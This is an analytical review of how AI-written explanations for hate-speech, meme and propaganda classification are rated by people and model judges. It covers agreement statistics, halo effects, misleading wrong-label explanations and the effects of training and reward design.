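| Arabic, plausibility | 4.42 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Arabic, informativeness | 4.26 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The real raters never agreed more closely than the imaginary ones, so these averages and agreement figures cannot rule out careless rating. The real raters may still have read the explanations carefully. They were experienced and had detailed guidelines, and they probably used some scores below 4, which lowers the index even if every score is well considered.

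A high average also limits how low the index can go. With three raters and an average of 4.72, the index is lowest when 21% of the explanations receive 5, 5 and 1, and the rest receive three 5s. The index is then −0.33 for the disputed explanations and 1 for the others, for an average of 0.72. The overall index could therefore seem acceptable even if one rater found a fifth of the explanations worthless and the other two found them perfect.

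Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing disagreement about the same explanation with the differences found across the whole dataset. For ratings treated as numbers,

alpha = 1 − D_same / D_all,

where D_same is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same explanation, and D_all is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. For the imaginary raters, both are about 0.40, because two ratings of the same explanation are no more alike than two ratings of different ones. Alpha is therefore about 0.

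The published average of 4.72 and index of 0.94 are compatible with any alpha from about 0 to 0.77, depending on how the low scores are distributed. Alpha is near the top of this range if a few explanations are very bad and all three raters score them low. Both teams have the individual ratings and could easily calculate alpha.

Correcting for chance can greatly lower an agreement figure. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, 21 raters scored 50 titles from 0 to 10 for accuracy and appeal. Their agreement was between 89% and 93% before the correction and between 0.54 and 0.70 after it. The paper used Gwet's coefficient, which differs from alpha but has a similar purpose.

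In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first had crowdworkers rate the informativeness and clarity of explanations from 1 to 7. Each worker had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 98% or more, but their agreement was low (alpha = 0.139). The researchers judged the ratings unreliable and hired graduate students instead, whom they trained with examples of low, moderate and high quality and tested before the rating began. Alpha rose to 0.721 overall and was 0.676 for explanations of implicit hate speech. Both Qatar teams took criteria from work by Huang's group but did not adopt this measure of agreement.

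### When almost every score is high

Alpha has its own weakness when nearly all the ratings are high. Suppose that 99 out of 100 explanations receive three 5s, and the last receives 5, 5 and 4. Of the 300 ratings, 299 are the same, but alpha is exactly 0 because we can't tell from a single 4 whether the raters would agree on which explanations are weaker. The average of r*wg is 0.999, which describes the similarity of the scores much better.

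If o1 really wrote 922 excellent explanations, attentive raters would have had little to distinguish, and a low alpha would be unfair to them. This is the best argument for the index the two teams chose. O'Neill recommends indices of this kind where absolute agreement matters, as it does before averaging several people's ratings. He also points out that they give a separate value for each rated item, so researchers can find the items that divided the raters, such as an explanation rated 5, 5 and 1. Readers cannot identify those items from the published averages.

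O'Neill warns that r*wg may rise as the average approaches either end of the scale. He describes an alternative, a_wg, that compares the variance with the largest variance possible at the observed average. It would not have helped here, because it needs at least four raters on a five-point scale and many more when the average is extreme. By his limits, an explanation averaging 4.72 would need 15 raters.

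A more practical remedy is to include some explanations known to be bad. If researchers replaced one in ten with an obviously unsuitable text, and attentive raters gave those texts a 1 or a 2, alpha would be about 0.8, but it would stay near 0 if the raters were not reading. Without such a check, the distribution of scores would at least show whether there were differences between the explanations for raters to agree about. A low alpha would be unsurprising if no explanation averaged below 4, but worrying if 50 did, because the raters would have disagreed about which ones were weak.

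The later human ratings in *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* may suggest roughly what alpha would be. For the Arabic memes, the average for faithfulness is 4.28 ± 0.33, and the index is 0.89. If 0.33 is the standard deviation of the average scores of individual texts, those averages have a variance of 0.11. But an index of 0.89 implies a variance of 0.44 among the three raters of a text, which alone would give the averages a variance of 0.44/3, or about 0.15. The averages would then vary no more than they would by chance if all the texts were equally good, so alpha would be about 0. The same is true of the other seven averages from that evaluation. The figure after the plus-minus sign may mean something else, so this estimate is not reliable, but it is a reason to publish alpha.

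### Whether the four criteria measure four things

The raters gave all four scores on one screen, after reading the same short text. Someone who likes an explanation may give it a 5 for everything, which psychologists call a halo effect. Four high averages are then much weaker evidence than high averages from four separate studies would be.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Before You Judge*, provide a useful comparison because their three models differed widely in quality. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then trained it on background knowledge about memes, and finally also on deciding whether a meme is hateful. Three master's students with experience of annotating hateful memes rated the explanations from 1 to 5, with human-written ones as a reference. They gave the following average scores:

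| Criterion | Original model | With background knowledge | Fully trained | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.79 | 0.32 |
| Informativeness | 2.35 | 3.74 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| Soundness | 2.14 | 3.51 | 3.67 | 1.53 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.39 | 3.82 | 4.06 | 1.67 |

Readability clearly measures something different from the other three criteria. The original model already wrote well, and the students recognised this even though they gave its reasons poor scores. Scores on the other three criteria rose almost in parallel. The training may have improved three separate qualities by similar amounts, but it is more likely that the students were largely judging whether the explanation was right about the meme's meaning each time.

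The Qatar group's follow-up places faithfulness and plausibility under "correctness", and clarity and informativeness under "communication quality". Its average human ratings for the Arabic memes fit this grouping closely, with 4.28 and 4.29 for the first pair and 4.55 and 4.54 for the second. But ratings of informativeness do not always follow those of clarity. Informativeness rose with soundness in the ratings by Xu's students, and it scored lower than the other qualities in the earlier ratings of the trained MemeXplain model on Arabic memes. The evidence suggests two or perhaps three distinct qualities, with faithfulness and plausibility the hardest to separate.

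Besides publishing the correlations between the scores, researchers could assign each criterion to different raters in future studies, so that an impression of one quality could not influence the score for another. This would require four times as many readings. Dropping one of two nearly identical scales would take less work and leave time to rate more explanations.

### A trained model with better ratings than its references

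In the meme study, the model was trained on GPT-4o's explanations, but on hateful memes its own explanations scored higher than GPT-4o's on all four criteria. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reference explanations are the best available.

| Explanations of hateful memes | Number rated | Faithfulness | Clarity | Plausibility | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's references | 2,000 | 4.01 | 4.18 | 4.04 | 4.10 |
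| The trained model | 100 | 4.41 | 4.44 | 4.43 | 4.54 |

On Arabic memes, the gains in plausibility and faithfulness were even larger. If the rated model is the one trained on English explanations, as it seems to be, its explanations scored 4.56 for plausibility, compared with 3.81 for the references, and 4.63 for faithfulness, compared with 3.91, while informativeness hardly differed.

Kmainasi and colleagues present these scores as evidence of strong performance and do not discuss how they compare with the references' scores. The comparison was not controlled. They describe the 100 items as representative but do not report how GPT-4o's explanations of the same 100 memes scored. If the raters judged the two sets at different times, they may also have become more generous or quicker.

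Another likely reason is that the trained model, unlike GPT-4o, could choose the label it had the better argument for. Raters who do not have to agree with the label may then prefer the trained model's explanation even when its label is wrong.

The scores suggest that raters saw the model's label. The model classified 72.1% of the Arabic test memes correctly, so about 28 explanations in a representative sample of 100 would support a wrong label. If raters had seen the correct label instead, the guidelines would have required them to give those explanations a 1 for plausibility. Even if every other explanation had received a 5, the average would have been only 3.9, but it was 4.56. Either the raters saw the model's label, or the sample contained far fewer errors than the full test set. If they saw the model's label, the high plausibility score shows that the model gave convincing explanations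 for its labels, including many that were wrong.

The trained model may also have written better explanations. A model that learns from 8,500 examples picks up what most of them have in common and may not copy the occasional odd argument or invented detail. Or it may have learned to write safer, more general texts that give raters less to object to. The rise in informativeness on hateful memes counts against this second explanation, but the lack of any rise on Arabic memes is consistent with it. Having the same people rate both explanations of each meme, in random order and without knowing which model wrote them, would be a much better test. A hundred memes would be enough to detect a difference of 0.4 points.

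### Model judges and similar averages

Human ratings are slow and expensive. Huang and colleagues paid $450 for 30 hours of work on 300 explanations, whereas ChatGPT scored them all in two hours for $2. At that price, the Qatar teams could use a model to score every training explanation, so it matters what kind of agreement its scores have with human ratings.

Suppose that people give five explanations average scores of 5, 4, 4, 2 and 5, and one model judge gives them 4, 3, 3, 1 and 4. The judge's average is one point too low, but it ranks the explanations exactly as people do. A second judge gives 2, 5, 4, 5 and 4. It has the same average as the people, 4.0, but gives its top score to the explanation that they liked least. For removing bad references, the first judge would work well with a lower threshold, but the second would be useless.

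Model judges have a good record of comparing whole systems. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain hateful memes before classifying them, and compared it with a model trained by a standard form of reinforcement learning. Five model judges scored, from 0 to 10, how well the explanations matched human-written ones. People rated how helpful the explanations were from 0 to 4, and the researchers converted these ratings to the 0-to-10 scale.

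| Judge | Standard training | ExPO-HM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.1 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-3 | 5.9 | 7.0 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss | 4.6 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

All five judges preferred ExPO-HM, but a judge's absolute score means little on its own. Gemma-3 gave the weaker model 5.9, which is higher than the scores GPT-5, Qwen3 and gpt-oss gave ExPO-HM. The judges also ranked these two models first and second among the five versions that Mei and colleagues compared. People rated only these two, so their ratings show only that the judges ordered this one pair correctly.

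The human ratings in this study are unusually informative because agreement between raters reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 and the scale described practical uses. A 2 meant that a moderator could use the explanation only with major edits, and a 4 meant that it was ready to use. The better model averaged 2.2. The trained MemeXplain model averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 on memes from the same collection. The models and the selection of memes differ, but a score above 4 for "informative" evidently does not guarantee that a moderator could use the explanation without edits.

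In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 ranked the three models in the same order as the students did on all four criteria. GPT-5's absolute scores were also close to the students'. For the soundness of the fully trained model, GPT-5 gave 3.56, the students 3.67 and GPT-4o mini 4.23. General leniency is a better explanation for GPT-4o mini's higher score than a preference for the style of GPT-4o, which wrote the background knowledge used for training, because GPT-4o mini was just as generous to the original model, which had received no such training.

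None of these results shows whether a judge can pick out the bad explanations in a set. Huang and colleagues came closer to testing this by correlating ChatGPT's scores for individual explanations with those of the trained students. Across three datasets and two criteria, the correlations ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. They were weaker for implicit hate speech than for logical reasoning or misinformation. Most of the scores for implicit hate speech were between 4 and 7 on the seven-point scale, so there was little difference to detect.

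When Huang and colleagues reduced the scale to "low" and "high", ChatGPT reached an F1 of 0.97 for the informativeness of the hate speech explanations. Their baseline scored 0.96, presumably because nearly all the explanations were in the "high" category. For clarity, ChatGPT was slightly worse than the baseline. On logical reasoning, where quality varied more, it beat the baseline for informativeness by 0.28. ChatGPT's ratings were also consistent across three runs, with an alpha of 0.743, but consistent ratings can still be wrong. The model was a version of GPT-3.5 from May 2023, and current models would probably do much better. Reference datasets with averages above 4 still present the same difficulty, because the judge has to find a few weak explanations among many good ones.

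*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* measures agreement between people and its two model judges, InternVL3.5 and Phi-3.5-Vision, with r*wg. The result is at least 0.93 for all criteria, and the researchers conclude that the judges were broadly aligned with people. For two scores that differ by d, the sample variance is d²/2, so

r*wg = 1 − d² / 8.

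An index of 0.93 therefore allows a typical difference of 0.75 points between the average human score and the average model score for the same text. If most human averages lie within a third of a point of their mean, as the figures above may indicate, a difference that large is enough to reverse the order of many pairs of texts.

Uncorrelated scores could produce the same result. For faithfulness on the Arabic memes, the human average is 4.28 and the average of the two judges is about 4.79. If both sets of scores had a standard deviation of 0.33 and no correlation, the expected value of d² would be 0.51² + 0.33² + 0.33², or about 0.48, and the index would be 0.94.

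On the Arabic memes, faithfulness had the lowest average of the four criteria in the human ratings and the highest in both judges' ratings. The judges' instructions defined faithfulness as being grounded in the visible content, and the human raters may have understood this differently or checked it more strictly. The team has human and model scores for 200 texts from each collection, so it could calculate how well the human and model rankings match without collecting new ratings.

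## Whether readers notice when an explanation is wrong

High ratings support a reference explanation only if raters give bad explanations lower ratings. A 4.5 is no evidence that a label is right if raters would also give a 4.5 to a fluent defence of the wrong label. The plausibility scores of the trained MemeXplain model suggest that raters can rate wrong explanations highly, but the published averages combine explanations for right and wrong labels. A direct test needs explanations that the researchers know to be wrong.

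### GPT-3's case for each label

The founding study is a 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues, who used GPT-3 to generate explanations supporting both labels for each tweet. They picked 100 tweets from HateXplain that the three annotators had labelled only "hateful" or "normal", with 25 tweets for each possible number of "hateful" votes, from zero to three. This gave 50 tweets with a "hateful" majority and 50 with a "normal" majority, and the vote was unanimous for half of each group.

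GPT-3 received four worked examples and then one of three kinds of prompt. A direct prompt asked why the tweet was hateful or why it was non-hateful. A step-by-step prompt added "Let's think step-by-step" to the start of GPT-3's answer. A context prompt asked only for the tweet's context and did not mention a label. The direct and step-by-step prompts each produced one explanation that agreed with the recorded label and one that contradicted it.

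The 2,400 respondents lived in the United States and came from two crowdwork platforms. They read a tweet with no explanation, with one explanation, with two opposing explanations side by side, or with the context, then rated how hateful it was from 1 to 5. Those who read an explanation also rated its fluency, informativeness, persuasiveness and soundness. Three people rated each tweet in each of the eight conditions.

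The table gives the average ratings of single explanations from the direct prompt.

| Recorded label | Explanation argues for | Fluency | Informativeness | Persuasiveness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | hateful (right) | 3.85 | 3.75 | 3.60 | 3.70 |
| Hateful | non-hateful (wrong) | 3.04 | 2.59 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Non-hateful | non-hateful (right) | 3.33 | 3.21 | 3.03 | 3.14 |
| Non-hateful | hateful (wrong) | 3.91 | 3.65 | 3.37 | 3.49 |

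Respondents clearly preferred the right explanation for hateful tweets, but they scored the wrong one higher on all four criteria for non-hateful tweets. With the step-by-step prompt, the right explanation scored 3.65 for soundness on hateful tweets and the wrong one scored 2.88. The scores were almost equal on non-hateful tweets, at 3.41 for the right explanation and 3.47 for the wrong one.

Across all 100 tweets, the direct explanations averaged 3.42 for soundness when they supported the recorded label and 2.92 when they contradicted it. They averaged about 3.6 when they argued for "hateful" and 2.7 when they argued for "non-hateful". Soundness ratings depended more on which label an explanation argued for than on whether that label matched the recorded one. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the non-hateful tweets contain slurs, which made it hard for GPT-3 to argue that they were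 non-hateful.

The recorded labels for the non-hateful tweets were also doubtful. Half of these tweets had one vote for "hateful", and respondents who read no explanation rated them 3.16 for hatefulness on average, just above the middle of the scale, so some of the explanations counted as wrong may have been right. The hateful tweets averaged 3.96, so their labels are more secure, and respondents did rate the wrong explanations lower for those tweets.

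They also rated those explanations less fluent, at 3.04 compared with 3.85. GPT-3 presumably wrote equally grammatical English for both sides, so people who disliked an argument seem to have rated its grammar lower too.

### How the explanations changed judgements

The next table shows how hateful the respondents found the tweets in each condition.

| What respondents read with the tweet | Non-hateful tweets | Hateful tweets |
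|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Direct case for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Direct case for "non-hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both direct cases | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step-by-step case for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step-by-step case for "non-hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step cases | 3.13 | 4.11 |
| Context | 2.82 | 4.05 |

The direct case for "hateful" raised the score of the non-hateful tweets by 0.48 points, or 60% of the original gap between the two groups. The direct case for "non-hateful" lowered the score of the hateful tweets by 0.39. Both changes were statistically significant. When respondents read both cases side by side, the averages moved by 0.15 points at most.

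The quality ratings poorly predicted how much an explanation would mislead readers. On non-hateful tweets, step-by-step explanations that argued for the label "hateful" scored 3.47 for soundness and 3.27 for persuasiveness, close to the 3.49 and 3.37 for direct explanations. But they raised the hatefulness score by only 0.09 points, compared with 0.48 for direct explanations.

Wang and colleagues also report that explanations caused respondents to misclassify about 20% of the tweets. They counted a tweet as misclassified if the majority verdict of respondents who read an explanation differed from that of respondents who read none. For example, three people who read no explanation of the tweet about banning the Nazis gave it hatefulness scores of 2, 2 and 4. Three others who read the direct case for "hateful" gave it 4, 1 and 4, although they rated the persuasiveness of that case at only 2.0.

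Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because different people judged the tweet each time. If each reader has a 70% chance of calling a tweet hateful, two separate panels of three will reach different majorities 34% of the time without any explanation. At 90%, they will differ 5% of the time. The changes in the average scores are better evidence, since chance would not consistently push them in the direction the explanation argued for.

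Of the 300 people who received the paired step-by-step explanations, 69 did not scroll to the end. These explanations averaged 173 words and did not always fit on a phone screen. Misclassifications fell further when those 69 people were excluded. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), a study of a general decision task, likewise found that participants often spent very little time on the explanations.

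Wang and colleagues describe the ratings as high, and both Qatar teams cite the survey in support, although no average reaches 4. Wang and colleagues also warn that the same explanations can mislead moderators, and advise caution in using them. The warning is at least as relevant to a reference dataset as the praise, because GPT-3 had the label when it wrote its explanations, as GPT-4o and o1 did when they wrote the references.

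GPT-3 is a very old model, and the respondents were crowdworkers who only had to pass an arithmetic question. A current model would probably write a better case for either label, but trained raters might be harder to mislead. The survey cannot show which difference matters more.

### Errors that raters noticed and errors they missed

The raters in *Explain the Flag* gave lower quality ratings to explanations of wrong classifications, even when the explanations were well written. The main results combine right and wrong classifications. In the table, the share of wrong flags is the proportion of texts flagged as hate speech that a majority of annotators had found harmless.

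| System and language | Wrong flags | Quality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, English | 8% | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Claude, French | 4% | 4.45 | 4.65 |
| Claude, Greek | 25% | 3.35 | 4.12 |
| Llama-based, English | 18% | 3.92 | 4.59 |
| Llama-based, French | 8% | 4.40 | 4.66 |
| Llama-based, Greek | 18% | 3.19 | 4.04 |

The researchers attribute the low Greek scores partly to wrong flags. Wrong flags cannot be the main reason for the Llama-based system's low score, because it made the same share of them in English and scored 0.73 points higher there. A weaker command of Greek or stricter Greek raters may account for the rest. In English alone, the system with more wrong flags scored 0.32 points lower for quality but only 0.07 lower for fluency.

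The raters most often complained of irrelevant information and wordiness. According to the researchers, explanations of misclassified texts tended to include extra material to justify the decision, and some exaggerated how toxic a text was. These raters worked with organisations concerned with hate speech and online safety. They had labelled the collection themselves, so they could compare an explanation with a verdict they had reached before reading it.

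Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked AI researchers how useful and trustworthy they expected a system to be if it explained its classifications of abusive language. The researchers then had an hour to work through up to 70 posts. For each post, they judged an explanation built from human annotations and, if they accepted it, rated three model-written explanations against it. When they rated usefulness and trustworthiness again afterwards, their ratings had fallen by 47.78% and 64.32%, respectively.

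Agreement within the 15-member panel was modest (alpha = 0.38). Four members named logical errors as the most common fault, and three named vagueness. The models were small or early, including FLAN-T5 and the seven-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, so the fall in ratings is weak evidence about explanations by GPT-4o or its successors. But it shows that people can mark down poor explanations sharply when they have an accepted one to compare them with.

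Eleven of the 15 wanted explanations that fit human reasoning, and three wanted explanations that fit the model's. Readers with the first preference will rate a sensible justification highly whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

Hee and Lee (2025), in *Demystifying Hateful Content*, included deliberate errors in their rating task. Their system, IntMeme, uses an image-reading model to interpret a meme before a classifier labels it. Three university students rated the interpretations of 150 hateful memes for clarity, accuracy, cultural relevance, helpfulness and recognition of hateful elements. Among them were 15 control items that paired a meme with the interpretation of a different one. The students were supposed to give these items low scores, but the account of the study does not report the scores they gave.

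The average ratings for the 150 memes at least show that the students were willing to criticise the interpretations. Clarity averaged 3.78 and accuracy 3.21, and 66 interpretations averaged 3 or less for accuracy. Low scores on the controls would also have shown that the students were looking at the memes, but not that they could recognise a bad argument, because an interpretation of the wrong meme mentions people and captions that are not there.

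One of Hee and Lee's examples contains a much less obvious mistake. The meme combines a picture of a crowd with rainbow flags and a question about when the reader last saw so many mentally ill people on a street. The model's interpretation describes the right picture and criticizes the stigma around mental illness, but it treats the meme as a comment on how common mental illness is and omits that the meme calls gay people mentally ill. Mismatched control items do not test whether raters would catch this kind of mistake.

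Aziz (2026), in *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, found raters who hardly noticed wrong classifications. Eight people assessed 100 hate speech classifications in four versions:

- the output of BERT, an older language model used here as the classifier;
- an explanation that a GPT model wrote on its own;
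- an explanation that the GPT model wrote after receiving BERT's label;
- the same with scores from SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to the classification.

The participants rated each version from 1 to 5 for plausibility, faithfulness and trustworthiness. They rated all the GPT explanations higher than BERT's bare output. Average trust was only 2% to 4% lower when the classification was wrong than when it was right.

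Aziz also compared the faithfulness ratings with a "ground truth" based on the words that HateXplain's annotators had highlighted, and found correlations below 0.03. This ground truth measures agreement with the annotators' reasons, not whether an explanation describes the classifier's decision. The result is still a problem for the Qatar guidelines, under which a faithful explanation should reflect the reasoning behind a human label. Adding the SHAP scores raised faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points but did not help participants recognise which explanations matched the highlights.

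The thesis had only eight participants and needs repeating, but there are similar findings from outside moderation. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) compared several kinds of explanation for product or content recommendations. Human raters gave the highest average rating to a kind that described user preferences and system functions that could not be factually correct. The differences among the top four kinds were small, but the false statements evidently did not keep this kind from ranking first.

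### Moderators and people who report posts

Professional moderators may be harder to mislead than crowdworkers. In the Snapchat experiment by Calabrese and colleagues, each set of 800 posts included 160 with deliberately wrong explanations. Of these, 80 broke no rule but came with an explanation of a supposed violation, and the other 80 were hateful but came with the wrong explanation.

The researchers made the wrong tags by deleting correct tags or inventing new ones, then edited them by hand so the mistakes would not be too obvious. One post reads "Women like me are scum? Shut up". The original tags mark "Shut up" as a rejection of the insult. Without that tag, the remaining tags present the post as an attack on women.

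The table shows the average decision times, calculated from the reported baseline and estimated effects, and the share of moderators whose speed clearly changed.

| Shown with the post | Seconds per post | Moderators clearly faster | Moderators clearly slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.14 | | |
| Text of the policy rule | 18.16 | 20% | 28% |
| Tags on the relevant words | 16.80 | 36% | 12% |

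Three people (12%) were slower with the tags, and all three had started the experiment with that condition. The posts differed from their usual work, so they may have needed time to adjust.

Moderators' accuracy did not change significantly, even on the harmless posts or the hateful posts with wrong explanations. How reassuring this is depends on which test was used, and the paper's description fits two. With 25 moderators each judging 80 harmless posts, a comparison that pooled all 2,000 judgements per condition could detect a change as small as about 2.5 percentage points, while a separate comparison for each moderator could detect only changes of about 13 points or more.

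The moderators did use the tags. In a survey afterwards, 60% said they had used them consistently and 32% when in doubt, and some complained about the inaccurate ones. They knew the policy well and could check a tag against the post at a glance, which probably protected them from being misled. A paragraph from GPT-4o contains an interpretation, which takes longer to check.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested wrong free-text explanations on working moderators. *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines the votes of several specialised classifiers on Reddit comments and has GPT-4o explain the outcome. Goyal and colleagues checked 120 of these explanations against the record of the votes and found all of them reliable. A moderator reading an explanation of a meme has no such record to check it against. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they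 did not study the effect on moderators.

In the closest recent experiment, described in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked 450 ordinary users in Germany to report illegal posts. The users saw a simulated feed with two illegal posts among ten harmless ones, and had to choose the provision of German criminal law that an illegal post violated. A third of them worked without AI, a third saw one suggested provision with a short rationale, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. Both groups with AI received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on the other.

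| AI assistance | Right provision when the AI was right | Right provision when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with a rationale | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against several provisions | 82.0% | 74.0% |

When the AI was wrong, more than half of the users who saw a single suggestion chose the wrong provision. Among users who saw arguments for and against, 74% still chose correctly, even though the researchers had tilted those arguments towards the wrong provision too. These users took a median of 236 seconds per decision, compared with 204 when the AI was right.

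Wrong suggestions harmed users' decisions most when the suggested provision was close to the right one, for instance incitement to crime instead of incitement to hatred. Users coped much better with suggestions that had nothing to do with the post. The interface both highlighted and explained the suggested provision, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the explanation and the highlighting. Wang's respondents saw no highlighted label, and the explanation alone shifted their judgements.

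### Rating explanations of the opposite label

The Qatar teams could have added a control to their evaluations. They could take 200 memes and have GPT-4o explain each one twice with the same prompt, once for the recorded label and once for the opposite label. Each rater would see only one of a meme's two explanations, with the label it supports, and would not know which label was recorded. At two minutes per reading, three ratings of each of the 400 explanations would take 40 hours.

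For each meme, the researchers would compare the two average scores and calculate

D = P(recorded label scores higher) + ½ × P(scores are equal).

D is 1 if the explanation of the recorded label always scores higher, and 0.5 if the scores carry no information about which label is right. If the recorded label's explanation scored higher on 120 of the 200 memes, tied on 40 and scored lower on 40, D would be 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7.

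The control would also show how well ratings can remove bad references. Let w be the share of wrong labels in a dataset, a the share of explanations of right labels that score at least 4, and b the same share for wrong labels. If the researchers keep only explanations with a score of at least 4, the share of wrong labels among them is

w × b / (w × b + (1 − w) × a).

Suppose w is 17%, the share of doubtful labels found among the HateXplain test posts, and a is 90%. Filtering then reduces the share of wrong labels to about 2% if b is 10%, but only to 12% if b is 60%. The individual ratings from the Qatar studies could provide a rough value for a, but they cannot provide one for b without explanations known to support wrong labels.

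Wang's survey comes nearest to this control, because GPT-3 generated explanations supporting both labels of every tweet and the respondents rated both kinds. Its main weaknesses are that the model is old and the labels are contested. Aziz's participants also rated explanations of right and wrong labels, but the wrong labels were BERT's mistakes. A classifier probably makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous posts, where a defence of the wrong label is easier to accept.

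Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, used a similar design with a newer model and common-sense questions. For each of 100 questions, GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against the correct answer and one incorrect answer. Crowdworkers then rated the answers from 1 to 5 for plausibility, with five ratings for each answer and type of argument. The table compares answers shown alone with answers shown with an argument in their favour.

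| Question set | Correct answer alone | Correct answer with argument | Incorrect answer alone | Incorrect answer with argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | 4.10 | 3.84 | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| General knowledge | 4.35 | 3.91 | 2.41 | 2.86 |

The supporting arguments made incorrect answers seem more plausible and, unexpectedly, correct ones less so. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. The plausibility gap between correct and incorrect answers shrank by more than 40% in both sets but did not disappear. Participants rated only the answers, so the study cannot show how they would have rated the arguments.

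A moderation version would have to omit the statement in the Qatar guidelines that several human annotators had produced the label, because that statement would be false for half of the explanations and would encourage raters to trust the label. For PropXplain, o1 would have to write both explanations without the annotators' notes, because the notes support only the recorded label.

GPT-4o might also refuse to defend an openly hateful meme as harmless, or write only a weak defense. The researchers would need to count refusals and compare the lengths of the explanations, because longer explanations can get higher ratings just for being longer. In the study of recommendations, the correlation between length and human ratings was 0.46.

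Reversing the labels of clear-cut memes produces errors that are easier to spot than the ones annotators make, so the control would probably underestimate b. The estimate would be more realistic if the control also included memes that annotators disagreed on, with their results reported separately.

The test could also vary the instructions, allowing half of the raters to set aside their opinion of the label, as the meme guidelines do, and asking the other half to decide first whether the label is right. If D were near 0.5 in the first group and near 1 in the second, that would mean raters can recognise wrong labels but the existing guidelines stop them from using that judgement in their scores.

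## Whether the explanations work as training data and scoring references

A developer may not mind that raters sometimes approve explanations that defend the wrong label, as long as the explanations improve the models trained on them. Kmainasi and colleagues reason this way when they write that their classification results "clearly highlight the advantages" of a dataset with explanations. The obvious test is to train the same model twice on the same items, once with labels alone and once with labels and explanations, and compare how many items each version labels correctly.

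### Training on memes and propaganda

The meme study used an 11-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. Kmainasi and colleagues wrote the training loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

total loss = label loss + W × explanation loss.

In one-stage training, the model learned labels and explanations together from the start. In two-stage training, W was 0 until the model had learned the labels, and then 1. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, including for the same model trained on labels alone.

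| Training | Hateful memes | Arabic memes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 77.7 | 68.0 |
| Labels and explanations together | 75.9 | 68.2 |
| Labels first, then both | 79.9 | 72.1 |

Accuracy overstates how well the one-stage model did on Arabic memes, because always answering "not propaganda" would be right 65.8% of the time. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. It was only 0.257 after one-stage training, compared with 0.452 after training on labels alone and 0.536 after two-stage training. The one-stage model must have done poorly on the rarer classes. Kmainasi and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the two tasks. Ordinary training also gives every word of the output equal weight, so when the explanation is 85 words long, the label gets about 1% of the total.

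The study warns against comparing its label-only results with the others because the label-only models learned from the original datasets, without explanations. But readers would want to measure the effect of that difference. A better reason for caution is that the two-stage model had more training: it started from the best label-only version and continued at a lower learning rate for more passes through the data. The study did not test a second stage with labels alone, which would have shown how much of the two-stage model's 2.2-point gain over the label-only model on hateful memes came from the explanations. The study's headline gain on these memes, also 2.2 points, is over another group's label-only system, which is a looser comparison than the one it warns against.

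For propaganda detection, Hasanain and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter Llama model with and without explanations. With two classes, micro-F1 is the share of correct labels.

| Training | Arabic macro-F1 | Arabic micro-F1 | English macro-F1 | English micro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0.780 | 0.794 | 0.686 | 0.766 |
| Labels and explanations | 0.760 | 0.775 | 0.675 | 0.781 |

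Training with explanations lowered three of the four scores slightly and raised the fourth. The micro-F1 differences amount to about 25 Arabic items and 14 English sentences. Hasanain and colleagues fairly conclude that the model performs comparably while also giving explanations, but this is not evidence that the explanations taught the model anything about propaganda.

### Rewarding similarity to the reference

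*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* goes further and makes the reference part of a reward. The team first trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels, explanations and step-by-step reasoning. The model then wrote 16 answers for each meme, a program scored them, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the average of the 16. The score was

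reward = 0.35 × format + 0.35 × label + 0.12 × similarity + 0.10 × reasoning length + 0.08 × explanation length.

Similarity here is METEOR, a measure of how many words an explanation shares with the reference. When all 16 answers have the right label and format and acceptable lengths, only similarity separates their scores, so it decides which answers the model learns to prefer, and a true explanation in unusual words is treated as a bad answer. This happens even though METEOR has a weight of only 0.12, which gives an answer with a METEOR score of 0.6 just 0.036 more than one with 0.3. The training method divides each answer's distance from the average by the spread of the 16 scores, so a small difference has a large effect when the scores are close together.

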